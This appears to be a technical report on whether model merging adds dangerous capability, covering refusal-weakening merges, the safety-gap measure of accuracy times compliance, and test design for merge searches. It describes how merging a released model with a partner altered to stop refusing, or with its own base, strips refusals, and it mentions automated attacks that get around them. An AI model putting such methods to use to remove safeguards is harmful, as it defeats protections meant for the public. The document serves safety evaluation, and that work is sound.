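| English mathematics parents | 18.4% and 30.0% |
| TIES with commonly used settings | 4.4% |
| DARE and TIES with commonly used settings | 35.2% |
| Best parent after fine-tuning on the practice problems | 43.2% |
| DARE and TIES with settings from the search | 52.0% |
| The same, with extra layers stacked from the Japanese parent | 55.2% |

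The merged model found by the search scored 22 points above the best parent, but with commonly used settings the same parents and method gained only about 5 points. The best coefficients added up to nearly 2, which amplified the parents' changes instead of averaging them, so someone who tried only plain averages would not have found this merge.

The search required the merged models to answer more than a million practice problems (1,000 × 1,069). It also needed problems whose answers a program could check, which are easy to get for school mathematics but much harder for many other skills.

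Akiba and colleagues repeated the experiment with two 13-billion-parameter models based on Llama 2. The parents scored 13.2% and 8.0%, and the merge scored 31.2%. They also varied the 7-billion-parameter experiment by adding up to eight irrelevant models, such as German and Arabic ones, to the original three. The score fell from 50.0% to 40.8%, still above the best parent's score. The method can therefore work even when some of the models are poorly chosen.

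Akiba and colleagues' merge beat the best fine-tuned parent by nearly 9 points, although both used the same practice problems. This is some evidence against the argument that a fine-tuning test already covers merging. But the researchers tried only supervised fine-tuning, for three passes through the data. More data or reinforcement learning might have closed the gap.

### Whether the skill was new

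The merge combined mathematical skill with Japanese but did not improve the mathematical skill. The merged model solved some Japanese problems that none of its three parents had solved. But WizardMath, one of the mathematics parents, could solve 83.2% of the problems in the larger English set from which the Japanese test came. Translating the questions for WizardMath and translating its answers back would probably have produced better results than the merged model did.

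The first set-up also did not bring out all of the parents' ability. Akiba and colleagues ran the same Japanese problems in a second set-up, which differed in several ways, including worked examples in the prompt. The Japanese parent's score rose from 9.6% to 29.6%, and WizardMath's rose from 18.4% to 38.8%. The merged model scored 50.0%, so its lead over the best parent shrank from 22 points to 11. Before crediting a merge with a new skill, a tester should put as much effort into prompting the parents as into prompting the merged model.

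Even the extra layers may sometimes help by bypassing a fault in one parent model. In the 13-billion-parameter experiment, one search produced a model that skipped a layer of the mathematics model on the first pass. Deleting that layer from the original mathematics model alone, without merging, raised its score from 8% to 10%. In other cases, the mathematics model had reasoned correctly but written its working in English, and the stacked layers from the Japanese model corrected the language.

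Translation is a less convincing explanation when a question depends on knowledge that only one parent has. Akiba and colleagues give examples of mathematics problems that require knowledge of Japanese culture. An English mathematics model might get these problems wrong even in translation. Individual examples don't show how often the merged model has this advantage.

In another case where the parents had different abilities, Akiba and colleagues merged their Japanese text model with the language part of LLaVA, a model that accepts images. The merged model's answers overlapped more with the reference answers than LLaVA's did, scoring 19.7 against 14.3 on 500 questions about pictures and 51.2 against 41.1 on 50 questions about scenes from Japan. The text model couldn't see the pictures, so the merge combined LLaVA's vision with the other parent's Japanese. However, most answers that weren't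 in Japanese scored zero, so part of the improvement may have come from answering in the right language.

Researchers have proposed similar merges for mathematics problems with diagrams. *Can MLLMs Absorb Math Reasoning Abilities from LLMs as Free Lunch?* (2025) describes adding a mathematics model's task vector to the language part of an image-and-text model and leaving the image encoder unchanged. *FRISM* (2026) attempts the same kind of transfer but works on selected patterns within each layer's changes. These harmless problems are convenient for testers because the mathematics parent can't read the diagram and the image model may be unable to do the mathematics.

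*Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs* (2025) gives a more detailed example, from finance, of a merge succeeding where both parents fail. The question was about the change in an investment figure from −$46 million to $20 million. The finance model took the wrong number from the table, and the mathematics model wrote about something unrelated. Their merge found both figures and calculated 20 − (−46) = 66. The paper calls this a genuine emerging ability.

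A single question that only the merged model answers correctly is weak evidence that merging added capability, because models often fail a question on one attempt and pass it on the next. Suppose that two parents and their merge each have an independent 30% chance of solving any given question. The merge alone would then solve about 15% of the questions (0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7), despite having no extra ability. A tester can check for this by giving the parents several more attempts at the questions that only the merge solved.

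### A skill that merging did not reproduce

Zhou and Rodolà tested merging on a skill that was weak in both parents but much stronger after joint training. They used activation oracles, which are adapters that let a language model read another model's internal activations and answer questions about them. One parent adapter was trained to classify activations, the other to answer questions about hidden instructions, and a third adapter to do both. The test was to discover a word that the model being read was hiding, a task none of the three adapters was trained on.

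Neither parent scored above 9.5%, while the jointly trained adapter scored 23.7%. Zhou and Rodolà tried a range of mixing weights, as well as task arithmetic and TIES, and the merges scored between 6.2% and 12.6%. The best merge beat the better parent by about 3 points but reached only 53% of the joint adapter's score. On the trained classification task, it reached 84% of the joint adapter's performance.

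To see why, they looked for the combination of the two parents that came closest to the joint adapter. If ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ are the parents' weight changes and ΔW_joint is the joint adapter's change, this means choosing α and β to

minimise ‖ΔW_joint − αΔW₁ − βΔW₂‖².

Weighted sums of the parents could not reproduce most of the change that joint training made. Measured by squared size, the closest combination accounted for only 37% of that change on Qwen3-8B and 30% on Gemma 2 9B. Choosing the weights α and β separately for each part of the network raised these shares only to 40% and 33%.

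Zhou and Rodolà then added the missing part back to the Qwen model a little at a time, and the score rose steadily from 9.7% to 23.7%, although the missing part alone scored zero. This shows that the joint adapter needed changes that neither parent had. It doesn't prove that every merge must fail, since a merge might produce different weights that give the model the same skill. All the merges they tried failed, which is more direct evidence, but they tested only one unusual skill and two parents.

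Training on both tasks together scored nearly twice as high as the best merge here, whereas merging beat fine-tuning in the Japanese mathematics experiment. The available data may explain much of the difference. The joint adapter was trained directly on both tasks, but Akiba and colleagues had only 1,069 problems for fine-tuning. The parent models they merged had been trained on far more data, including 100 billion tokens of Japanese text in one case, and much of that data was not public. This fits the earlier argument that a fine-tuning test can replace a merge search only if its data is as good as the data used to train the merge partner.

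## Separating lost refusals from new ability

A merged model can score higher than the released model on a dangerous-capability test just because it refuses less. To find out whether merging added ability, a tester has to measure ability and willingness separately, and compare the merged model with a version of the released model without safety mitigations.

### Multiplying accuracy by compliance

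Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, describe open-source software that measures both. It combines them in an estimate of what they call a model's effective dangerous capabilities:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate.

Accuracy is the model's score on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cyber security. The questions are mild enough that models rarely refuse them. The software also takes as the model's answer whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the first token, instead of having it write one, so even a model that would have refused gets a score. The compliance rate is the share of 1,111 open requests for help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks that the model complies with, as judged by an automatic grader.

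The safety gap is the increase in this product when someone removes a model's safeguards. Dombrowski and colleagues measured it in ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. In the Llama models, accuracy on the biology questions ranged from about 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Compliance typically rose from under 5% to as much as 95%. The Qwen models showed a similar pattern.

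The gap widened as models got larger, and simple arithmetic explains why. If accuracy stays at a while compliance rises from c₀ to c₁, then

safety gap = a × (c₁ − c₀).

If compliance rose from 5% to 95% in every model, the gap would be about 0.50 for the smallest Llama and 0.77 for the largest. The largest model's gap would be wider because the model contains more knowledge, even if its safeguards were no easier to remove.

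Dombrowski and colleagues describe the product as only a proxy, which may overstate the danger if a model is worse at dangerous questions than at the mild ones. Guessing also inflates it, because a model that knows nothing gets about 25% of four-option questions right and so would score 0.25 with full compliance.

The product also assumes that a model is equally accurate on the requests it answers and the requests it refuses. Suppose a model could correctly answer 60% of a set of requests but complies with only half of them. The product is 0.30, but the true share of correct answers could be as low as 0.10, if the model could have correctly answered every request it refused, or as high as 0.50, if it correctly answered every request it complied with. At 95% compliance, the range is only 0.55 to 0.60. The measure is more dependable for unmitigated models than for models that still refuse a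 lot.

### A merge that adds nothing but compliance

The following figures are invented. A tester measures a released model, a merge of it with some partner, and an unmitigated version of it.

| Model | Accuracy | Compliance rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Merged | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Unmitigated | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.57 |

Measured against the released model, the merge seems to have raised the danger ninefold. Splitting the increase into its two factors shows where it came from:

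0.558 / 0.06 = (0.62 / 0.60) × (0.90 / 0.10) ≈ 1.03 × 9.

Nearly all of the increase comes from greater compliance. The merged model's product of compliance and accuracy is no higher than that of the unmitigated model, which anyone with the weights could make without merging in a second model. The two-point difference in accuracy might be a small real gain or chance, since each score on a test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

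The unmitigated model is the right comparison because someone who has a released model's weights can remove its refusals. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise recommends that assessors judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning, rather than by its behaviour as released.

The product alone can also hide a real gain. Suppose another merge has an accuracy of 0.75 but a compliance rate of only 0.60. Its product is 0.45, below the unmitigated model's 0.57, even though its accuracy is considerably higher. Removing its remaining refusals could raise the product to about 0.71. Testers should therefore report accuracy and compliance separately, as *Mind the Mitigation Gap* does with its illustrative thresholds of 60% for accuracy and 20% for compliance.

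A badly made unmitigated model can make a merge look better than it is. When Dombrowski and colleagues removed safeguards by fine-tuning, the quality of the Llama models' answers to harmless trivia questions typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, although their multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed. A second method, which needed no training, left quality about the same. If a tester's unmitigated model is damaged in this way, a merge may beat it on written tasks just by avoiding the damage. A shorter account of the work, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), also warns that its small data sets may not bring out everything a model can do. Before crediting a merge with new ability, the tester should check that the unmitigated model performs as well as the released one on harmless written tasks.

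### What merging does to refusals

Researchers knew that merging could weaken refusals before they had studied the effect systematically. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) credits Hammoud and colleagues with showing in 2024 that simply merging skilled models into a safety-trained one makes it less safe. Hammoud and colleagues judged safety by running a classifier on the answers to a fixed set of prompts. Their proposed remedy uses synthetic safety data and has to be repeated for each merge. An attacker would have no reason to apply it, though an ordinary user might.

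Ma and colleagues' benchmark, SkillSafe-Bench, covers 120 merged models. They merged each of three released models separately with two partners: an adapter trained on mathematics, and a public model already altered to stop refusing. For each pair, they used four merging methods and five merge coefficients, λ. They then gave every merged model 400 harmful requests, and counted an answer as harmful only if two automatic judges agreed that it was. The table gives the percentage of requests that drew a harmful answer from the models merged with task arithmetic.

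| Released model | Before merging | Mathematics, λ = 0.2 / 0.6 / 1.0 | Altered model, λ = 0.2 / 0.6 / 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5 | 17.5 / 10.0 / 10.7 | 26.8 / 46.0 / 60.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.0 | 7.5 / 7.7 / 7.5 | 18.2 / 30.7 / 53.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.3 | 51.5 / 65.0 / 65.2 | 50.7 / 59.0 / 65.2 |

Merging with the mathematics adapter left refusals intact in Qwen and Llama, which already refused most requests. It weakened refusals in Mistral, which already gave harmful answers to almost half of the requests. Ma and colleagues attribute most of the apparent safety gains in Qwen and Llama to scoring errors, mainly on requests for copyrighted text. A separate check found no verbatim copying in those answers.

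For Qwen and Llama, the rate of harmful answers depended far more on the partner than on the merging method. At full strength, replacing the mathematics adapter with the altered model raised the rate by 45 to 50 points, whereas the four methods never differed by more than 3.5 points for the same partner and coefficient. For Mistral, however, both partners led to about the same rate. Testers need to measure the compliance rate of each merge, because even a harmless partner may reduce refusals.

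Qwen's other scores confirm that a model's willingness to answer harmful requests can change while its ability stays the same. When Ma and colleagues merged Qwen with the altered model at λ = 0.6, harmful answers rose from 19.5% to 46.0%, but it still solved 80% of school mathematics problems and still scored 74% on a general knowledge test. Merging Qwen with a differently made model that had weak refusals had almost the same effect, with harmful answers rising to 47% and the mathematics score at 79%. The mathematics and general knowledge tests covered harmless material, so they don't rule out a change in hazardous knowledge, but they gave no sign that merging had made Qwen more capable.

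The apparent effect of a merge also depends on how hard the tester tries to get past refusals. On a random subset of 50 requests, the unmerged Qwen gave harmful answers to 24% and the merge with the altered model to 52%. When Ma and colleagues used an automated attack to get around refusals, the figures rose to 48% and 54%. The difference shrank from 28 points to 6 because the attack got harmful answers from the unmerged model almost as often as the merge gave them without an attack. The attack had much less effect on Llama, raising the unmerged model's figure only from 20% to 22%. With 50 requests, the uncertainty on each figure is more than ten points either way, but the Qwen result is another reason not to treat a released model's refusals as a measure of what it can do.

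Merging can also cause the opposite error and make a capable model look incapable. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to sort medical prompts into four levels of harm, and another to refuse harmful prompts. The first sorted 77% of prompts correctly, and the second refused 88% of a set of adversarial requests. Merges of the two, made by four methods, still refused 81–85% of those requests but sorted only 0.6–12.9% of prompts correctly.

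Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to the difference in size between the two task vectors. In each layer, the changes from refusal training were four to five times as large as those from classifier training, so they dominated the merge even though the two vectors were nearly orthogonal. When the researchers cut the refusal data to match the classifier's 9,000 examples, one merging method reversed the outcome, recovering 20% accuracy while refusals dropped to 29%. Merges made with the other three methods still classified badly.

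These merges had probably not lost all ability to recognise harm. Random guessing among four equally common levels would be right about 25% of the time, so a score of 0.6% probably means that the model rarely gave a level at all, perhaps because it refused or answered in the wrong format. Reading the probabilities of the permitted answers directly, as Dombrowski and colleagues do, could help distinguish lost skill from unwillingness to answer.

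### Merging a tuned model back towards its base

The most direct evidence on hazardous knowledge comes from merging a base model with its own instruction-tuned version, which the developer has trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) interpolated between the two models' weights to make a series of models, from λ = 0 (the base) to λ = 1 (the tuned model). They mainly wanted to correct the overconfidence that instruction tuning causes, but they also checked whether moving back towards the base made models less safe, by running WMDP and ToxiGen (a test of toxic language on which a higher score is safer) at nine settings from λ = 0.1 to 0.9.

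| Model and test | Base | Range of the nine merges | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, WMDP | 60.8 | 60.7–62.5 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ToxiGen | 60.3 | 57.8–59.3 | 82.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B, WMDP | 56.2 | 57.2–58.8 | 56.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B, ToxiGen | 43.2 | 43.2–58.2 | 86.4 |

Hazardous-knowledge scores stayed nearly flat, at roughly 60–62% for the Qwen merges. But moving just a tenth of the way back to the base model lowered Gemma's ToxiGen score by 28 points and Qwen's by nearly 25. The safety training was fragile, and weakening it exposed little or no additional hazardous knowledge.

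Some merges scored slightly higher on WMDP than both parents, by up to 1.7 points for Qwen and 2.4 for Gemma. Chance could account for some of this, since each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points and these are the largest gains among nine merges per model. But all nine Gemma merges and six of the nine Qwen merges beat both parents, so a small real effect is plausible.

If the effect is real, it is probably not specific to hazardous knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, a harmless test of knowledge and reasoning, the best Gemma merge beat its better parent by 1.9 points, and the best Qwen merge, again from the same model as before, beat its better parent by 2.3. Merging with the base seems to have made the models slightly better at multiple-choice questions in general, perhaps by bringing out knowledge that instruction tuning had made harder to reach. A tester who sees a merge gain two points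 on a test of hazardous knowledge should check whether it gained as much on a harmless one.

Merging a model with its base does not always recover lost knowledge. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) describes merging a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base with its code-trained version. Compared with the code model, the merged model forgot a moderate amount and gained little. The paper suggests that the two sets of weights may have drifted further apart than is usual in work on merging.

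### Whether a public base sets the floor

Hu and colleagues argue that the base model is a "Safety Floor". Anyone can download the base, which has had no safety training, so a merge of the base and its tuned version can't be less safe than what is already available. If the argument holds, testers can ignore such merges whenever the base is public.

It holds approximately for hazardous knowledge, since the merges scored at most 2.6 points above the base on WMDP. It isn't strictly true even in Hu and colleagues' own figures, where all nine Qwen merges scored 1.0 to 2.5 points below the base on ToxiGen.

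A more serious problem is that a base model is often of little use to an attacker. Without instruction tuning, it tends to continue a text instead of doing what the user asks. In tests, Gemma's base model followed 19% of precise instructions and solved 16% of hard mathematics problems, compared with 77% and 56% for the tuned model. The merge at λ = 0.9 kept almost all of this ability, with 76% and 55%, but its ToxiGen score was 58.2, compared with the tuned model's 86.4. The equivalent Qwen merge kept less, following 57% of instructions compared with the tuned model's 71%.

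A merge can therefore be more dangerous than both parents even if it is less able than the tuned model and less willing than the base. In another invented example, ability is the share of tasks a model can complete when it tries:

- base: 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18
- tuned model: 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06
- merge: 0.58 × 0.80 = 0.46

The merged model's product of ability and compliance is more than twice the base's, although its ability is below the tuned model's and its compliance is below the base's. The product is still lower than the 0.57 that an unmitigated version of the tuned model would reach. ToxiGen doesn't measure compliance with dangerous requests, so Hu and colleagues' results don't show how often this happens, but they are evidence that testing a public base is not a safe substitute for testing an unmitigated version of the tuned model.

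One reply is that a capable attacker could fine-tune the public base model to follow instructions without teaching it to refuse. That would raise the baseline, but only as far as the attacker's data and computing power allow. An outsider starting from the base model would have to reproduce the developer's later training, which may have been expensive, while someone with the tuned weights already benefits from it.

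The argument also doesn't cover partners made by other people, because merging with one adds changes that neither the base nor its tuned version has. The base's score therefore sets no limit on what the merge can do. If the base is public, people can already merge the partner with it. The added risk from releasing the tuned model then depends on how much more capable the partner's merge with the tuned model is than its merge with the base, so a tester has to make both merges and compare them.

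The argument also doesn't apply to a base model that isn't public yet. If a developer publishes a base model and its tuned version on the same day, the decision to release them creates the floor, so any hazardous knowledge in the base is part of the risk the developer is deciding whether to take. If the developer releases only the tuned model and keeps the base private, outsiders can't make merges that require the base, but they can still merge the tuned model with other models fine-tuned from it.

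### Hazardous ability beyond both parents

No one appears to have published a test of whether merging a model with a third-party partner raises its hazardous capability above that of both parents. Hu and colleagues came closest with their WMDP results, but they merged models only with their own bases, and the small gains they saw were similar in size to those on a harmless test. Ma and colleagues used third-party partners but measured harmful answers, mathematics and general knowledge, not hazardous knowledge. Zhou and Rodolà tried to reproduce a jointly trained skill by merging and failed, but the skill was reading a model's internal activations, which is too unusual a task to settle the question.

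The shortage of suitable public tests may partly explain the lack of public experiments. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no benchmark that pairs realistic high-risk requests with expert answers, and noted that publishing one could be a security risk. Developers or governments may have tested merges in private. WMDP could be used for a first public experiment, but its multiple-choice questions are poorly suited to detecting the kind of gain that merging has produced elsewhere. The large improvement in Japanese mathematics came from using two skills together in a written solution. A merged model could gain a similar combination of skills in a hazardous field while its score on factual questions stayed the same.

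## Choosing partner models and running the test

No published test shows whether a merge adds hazardous ability, so anyone who wants to know has to design one. They can do most of the work with harmless tasks and run the hazardous test on only a few merged models at the end.

### Listing compatible models

Merging works best between models with a common base, so the tester starts with the family tree of the model under test, much of which is public. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. A model's tags can name its parent and show whether it is a fine-tuned version, an adapter, a merge or a quantized copy. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) reports roughly 3 million parent–child links in a snapshot from July 2025. A short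 program can follow the links down from the base to produce a first list of candidate partners.

Many models on that list will be useless as partners. In Laufer and colleagues' data, IBM's Granite 3.1 had 18 direct descendants. Thirteen were quantized copies, which add no skill, and five were fine-tuned versions. Only two of the fine-tuned versions had descendants of their own, yet the whole family came to 147 models over five generations. A tester can therefore drop the quantized copies but should check every generation of descendants.

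The records also have gaps. About a third of the models that Laufer and colleagues found had no model card, the page on which a developer describes a model. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) sorts 143 models from the Qwen2.5-7B family into fine-tuned, merged and "other", which includes models whose parents are unknown. The instruction-tuned version had the most links in that family, more than the original base. If a partner's developer started from the instruction-tuned version, the tester should subtract that version's weights from the partner's to get the partner's task vector.

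Where the records are unclear, a tester can use the weights to check whether one model derives from another. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) instructs its annotators to count a model as derived only if it reuses the other's weights, not just its architecture or code. To apply this rule, a tester can check that the layers have the same sizes and then measure how far apart the weights are. WizardCoder's weights, for example, were far closer to those of its true base than to those of Llama 2. The layer sizes are normally in a configuration file. According to *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), models without this file are used much less, so leaving them out should matter little.

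For each remaining model, the tester records the exact version, parent, size and main skill. The skill takes the most work to establish. Hugging Face's task labels separate broad types, such as text generation and image classification, but don't show whether a text model is good at planning, so the tester has to read the model card and run a short test.

### Choosing partners for missing abilities

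A threat scenario usually depends on several general abilities, such as planning a long project, writing working code or reading technical documents in several languages. The tester can measure the unmitigated model on harmless tasks for each ability, then look for partners that are strong where it is weak. Suppose the model scores 80% on coding, 75% on translation and 30% on planning long projects. A partner that is good at planning could then help most. Choosing partners this way keeps hazardous material out of the early stages.

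A partner model may lack the skill its description claims. Hitit and colleagues found that most of the public checkpoints they collected had a lower average score across 16 benchmarks than their own base model. A checkpoint could still be better at its speciality, so the tester should compare it with the model under test on that skill alone and drop it if it is no better.

A useful partner model can also weaken an ability the scenario requires. *Merge and Conquer* (2026) describes merging instruction-following models with models adapted to particular languages. Giving the language-adapted model a larger share tended to make the merged model worse at following instructions, but its benchmark and translation scores didn't fall sharply, so a test of language skill alone would miss the loss.

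### Setting a search budget

Suppose the tester settles on five partners. Merging the model with one partner at a time gives 5 combinations, and merging it with two at a time gives another 10. With three merging methods and five merge coefficients, the number of merges is

(5 + 10) × 3 × 5 = 225.

This assumes that both partners in a pair have the same coefficient. If each has its own, a pair has 25 possible settings instead of 5, and the total rises to

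(5 × 5 + 10 × 25) × 3 = 825.

The budget should be at least as large as the assumed actor could manage, which can be a lot even for one person with a gaming computer. Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025) estimate in *MERGE³* that the 1,000-merge search behind the Japanese mathematics model would take well over a month on a single consumer graphics card. Their method makes scoring fifty times faster, so a month of scoring would take less than a day. A home user could therefore score 225 merges, and a test that stopped after 20 would underestimate what that person could do.

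To estimate the answers that a merge hasn't given, MERGE³ sets the probability of a correct answer to question i at

1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ · γ + βᵢ)),

where γ describes the model's abilities, αᵢ the abilities that the question requires, and βᵢ its difficulty. The method treats a merged model's abilities as a weighted sum of its parents' abilities, so it only has to estimate the weights. Mencattini and colleagues found that this improved their estimates. But it could misjudge a merge whose ability is not a simple mixture of its parents', which is the kind a capability tester most wants to find.

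*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) offers another guide to a reasonable budget. TamperBench is a toolkit for testing whether the safeguards of open-weight models survive modification. In the main experiments, the researchers ran 40 trials of each attack on each of 21 models, with different settings each time.

None of TamperBench's nine attacks is a merge. Eight fine-tune the model on either harmless or harmful data, and the ninth alters its internal activations while it runs. The toolkit accepts new attacks, so a tester could add merging and search over partners, methods and coefficients. However, the main safety score measures how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. The existing attacks already pushed this score above 0.74 for every model, so merging could add little to it. A tester looking for new abilities would need a separate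 capability test.

### Predicting which merges will work

A search finds good merges sooner if it tries the most promising ones first, but researchers disagree about how to recognise them.

In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) repeatedly merged each of many adapters with random sets of others and measured how often its training survived. The best predictor of survival was how well the base model already knew the material. In one experiment, each adapter corrected a single factual error made by a 3-billion-parameter model. Corrections survived more often when the base model had already given the right answer nearly as much probability as its wrong one. Another experiment used 81 public adapters for different tasks, and the adapters for tasks the base model already did well survived best. The size of the weight changes predicted little, although the adapters that survived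 worst had unusually large changes.

This suggests that merging best preserves skills the base model nearly had, which better elicitation might have brought out anyway. A skill entirely new to the base is more likely to be lost. So if a merge with a low coefficient fails, the tester shouldn't conclude that the skill can't be transferred. Rahamim and colleagues preserved more of the weaker skills by giving greater weight to adapters for tasks on which the base did badly, though they tried this on only four tasks. A tester can similarly include high coefficients for partners whose skills the base lacks.

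The single-fact experiment also combined each adapter with 50 others, which is much harsher than an ordinary merge. Its results may not hold when a tester merges only two models.

Rahamim and colleagues concluded that mergeability is mainly a property of the adapter itself, since the most robust adapters survived merging regardless of partner. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Demystifying Mergeability*. They merged 190 pairs of image classifiers by five methods and tried to predict the results from 28 measurements of each pair. The most useful measurements varied with the merging method. The most consistent predictor across methods was the distance between the two models' gradients on a few examples, and pairs with closer gradients merged better.

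Zhou and colleagues' predictions for held-out tasks had a correlation of 0.45–0.70 with the actual results, depending on the method and the model. A correlation of 0.6 accounts for only about 36% of the variation, which is too little to establish their claim that a small gradient distance is necessary for a good merge. Since they tested only image classifiers, a tester of language models might use gradients to decide which merges to try first, but not to rule any out.

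For language models, comparing hidden states has better evidence behind it. Cao and colleagues ran five examples from each task through every model and measured how far apart the final hidden states were. In one group of eight adapters, one task lost 71% of its performance after merging. Using the distances, they replaced that task's adapter with one more like the others, and the worst loss in the group fell to 18–19%. The replacement gave up the original skill, so a tester who needs that skill can't use this fix.

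No merging method is reliably best, so a search should include several. In *SimMerge*, Bolton, Aakanksha and colleagues (2026) merged 240 pairs of 7-billion-parameter models by three methods. Plain averaging was best for 96 pairs, SLERP for 88 and TIES for 56. SLERP follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. The best method also varied in *Merge and Conquer*, depending on the language and the model.

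Bolton and colleagues trained a small network to choose the merging method from comparisons of the two models that take little compute. Across four kinds of task, the merges it chose closed 65% of the gap between a non-specialist and a specialist, compared with 42% for the best single method. But training the network required the results of 720 merges (240 × 3), more than three times as many as the 225-merge search it might replace. Training one makes sense for an organisation that tests many models from the same base, but not for a single test.

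Software can automate some of these checks. *MergeSE* (2026) describes an open-source tool that checks whether two checkpoints are compatible, merges them and benchmarks the result. Its evaluation used models that detect duplicated code. Such tools can prevent wasted effort, but they can't yet replace the search. Song and Zheng still list as an open question when a merged model will provably outperform its parents.

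### Screening on harmless tasks

Hazardous tests take up experts' time and produce sensitive answers, so the tester should narrow down the merges first. For the 225 merges above, a plan might be:

1. Ask each merged model 20 easy questions and set aside any that can't produce readable answers.
2. Score the rest on 200 harmless problems that need both the partner's skill and the strengths of the model under test.
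3. Retest the best 15 on 500 new harmless problems.
4. Take the best three to the hazardous test, along with one chosen at random from those that passed the first step.

The randomly chosen model is a check on the screening. If it does as well as the three finalists on the hazardous test, screening with harmless problems may have selected for the wrong thing. One model is too few to prove this, but that result would be a reason to test several more.

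The harmless problems should involve the same kind of work as the hazardous test. If that test requires a long written solution, a multiple-choice quiz is a poor way to choose the finalists. For planning and coding, the tester might ask for a program that schedules deliveries under changing conditions and check it automatically.

### Choosing what to compare the merge with

A merged model's score means little without the scores of the alternatives. The table gives invented results in which the merge combines the unmitigated model with one partner.

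| Model or set-up | Score | What the comparison with the merge reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 12% | The whole change, including lost refusals |
| Unmitigated model | 40% | The change once refusals no longer matter |
| Partner alone | 44% | Whether the merge beats what is already public |
| Router between the two models | 50% | Whether the merge beats simply using both |
| Fine-tuned model, at equal cost | 53% | Whether the merge beats ordinary training |
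| Merged model | 55% | – |
| Fine-tuned model, then merged | 60% | Whether the two techniques work better together |

The merge beats the released model by 43 points, but 28 of those come from removing refusals. It beats the partner by 11 points, the router by 5 and the fine-tuned model by only 2. A fine-tuning test alone would still have underestimated an attacker who both fine-tuned and merged, because merging the fine-tuned model with the partner raises its score by 7 points.

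Testers can easily overlook the partner's own score when the merge seems impressive. In Bolton and colleagues' tests, merges of two models scored 14.5% below the specialist on average, even when the researchers' network chose the merge. If the partner refuses hazardous questions, the tester should use an unmitigated version of it too, or the partner's score will be misleadingly low.

"Equal cost" should cover the whole search, since merging itself costs almost nothing. Suppose each of the 225 merges answers 200 questions at 500 tokens each, for a total of 22.5 million tokens. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, and training takes about six. The same amount of computation would therefore pay for fine-tuning on

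22.5 million × 2 / 6 = 7.5 million tokens.

Actual running times will differ, because graphics cards usually generate text less efficiently than they train on it. The tester should also make the practice questions used to choose the merge available for the fine-tuned model, and spend about as much staff time on that model as on the merge.

The router can be a simple rule, such as sending coding questions to one model and everything else to the other. The tester should settle the rule using practice questions. If a question counts as solved whenever either model gets it right, the pair has two attempts, so the merged model needs two as well. If a task needs both skills in a single answer, it is fairer to compare the merged model with the two models taking turns on the task.

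All the set-ups should have the same tools, number of attempts and limit on answer length. Each also needs a prompt that suits it, prepared with equal effort.

### Allowing for luck

The best score in a large search is partly luck. Suppose 40 merges all have a true accuracy of 50% and each answers 100 questions. The standard error of each score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

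If the scores are independent, the highest of the 40 will be about 2.16 standard errors above the true value on average:

50% + 2.16 × 5 points ≈ 61%.

The top-scoring merge appears to be 11 points better than the rest, although all 40 are equally good. With 225 merges, the expected best score rises to about 64%. Using 1,000 questions instead of 100 would lower the expected best score among 40 merges to about 53%, which is still too high.

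Real merges aren't independent. Many share the same parents and get the same questions wrong, so their scores tend to be correlated. This usually makes the exaggeration smaller, but it is difficult to calculate by how much. The straightforward remedy is to choose the winner on one set of questions and measure it on another that wasn't used in the search. In the example, the winner's expected score on the new questions would be 50%.

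The new question set has to be large enough for the comparison the tester wants to make. If two models each score around 50% on 400 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points, so a 5-point lead could easily be due to chance. With 1,600 questions, the standard error falls to about 1.8 points. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces the error further, because the difficulty of the questions then affects both scores.

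Luck can inflate scores again at the final stage. If three equally good finalists each answer 200 hazardous questions, the highest score will be, on average, about 3 percentage points above the finalists' true level. The tester can avoid this by choosing one finalist in advance as the main result, or by reporting all three scores. The other set-ups need the same precaution, since the best of 20 fine-tuning runs will also have benefited from luck.

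### Recognising faulty results

A broken merge often produces visibly faulty text, which may repeat a phrase endlessly, stop before answering or copy an example from the prompt. Hossain and colleagues saw all of these faults in models given training meant to protect their safeguards. One of them, Llama-3-8B-TAR, failed to give the required answer letter in 22% of its responses, so the automatic grader marked them wrong. When a language model graded the answers instead, the score rose only from 18% to 24%, still far below the original model's score of about 45%, so most of the loss did not come from the grading method. A tester can make the same check by reading a sample of failed answers and regrading them by another method.

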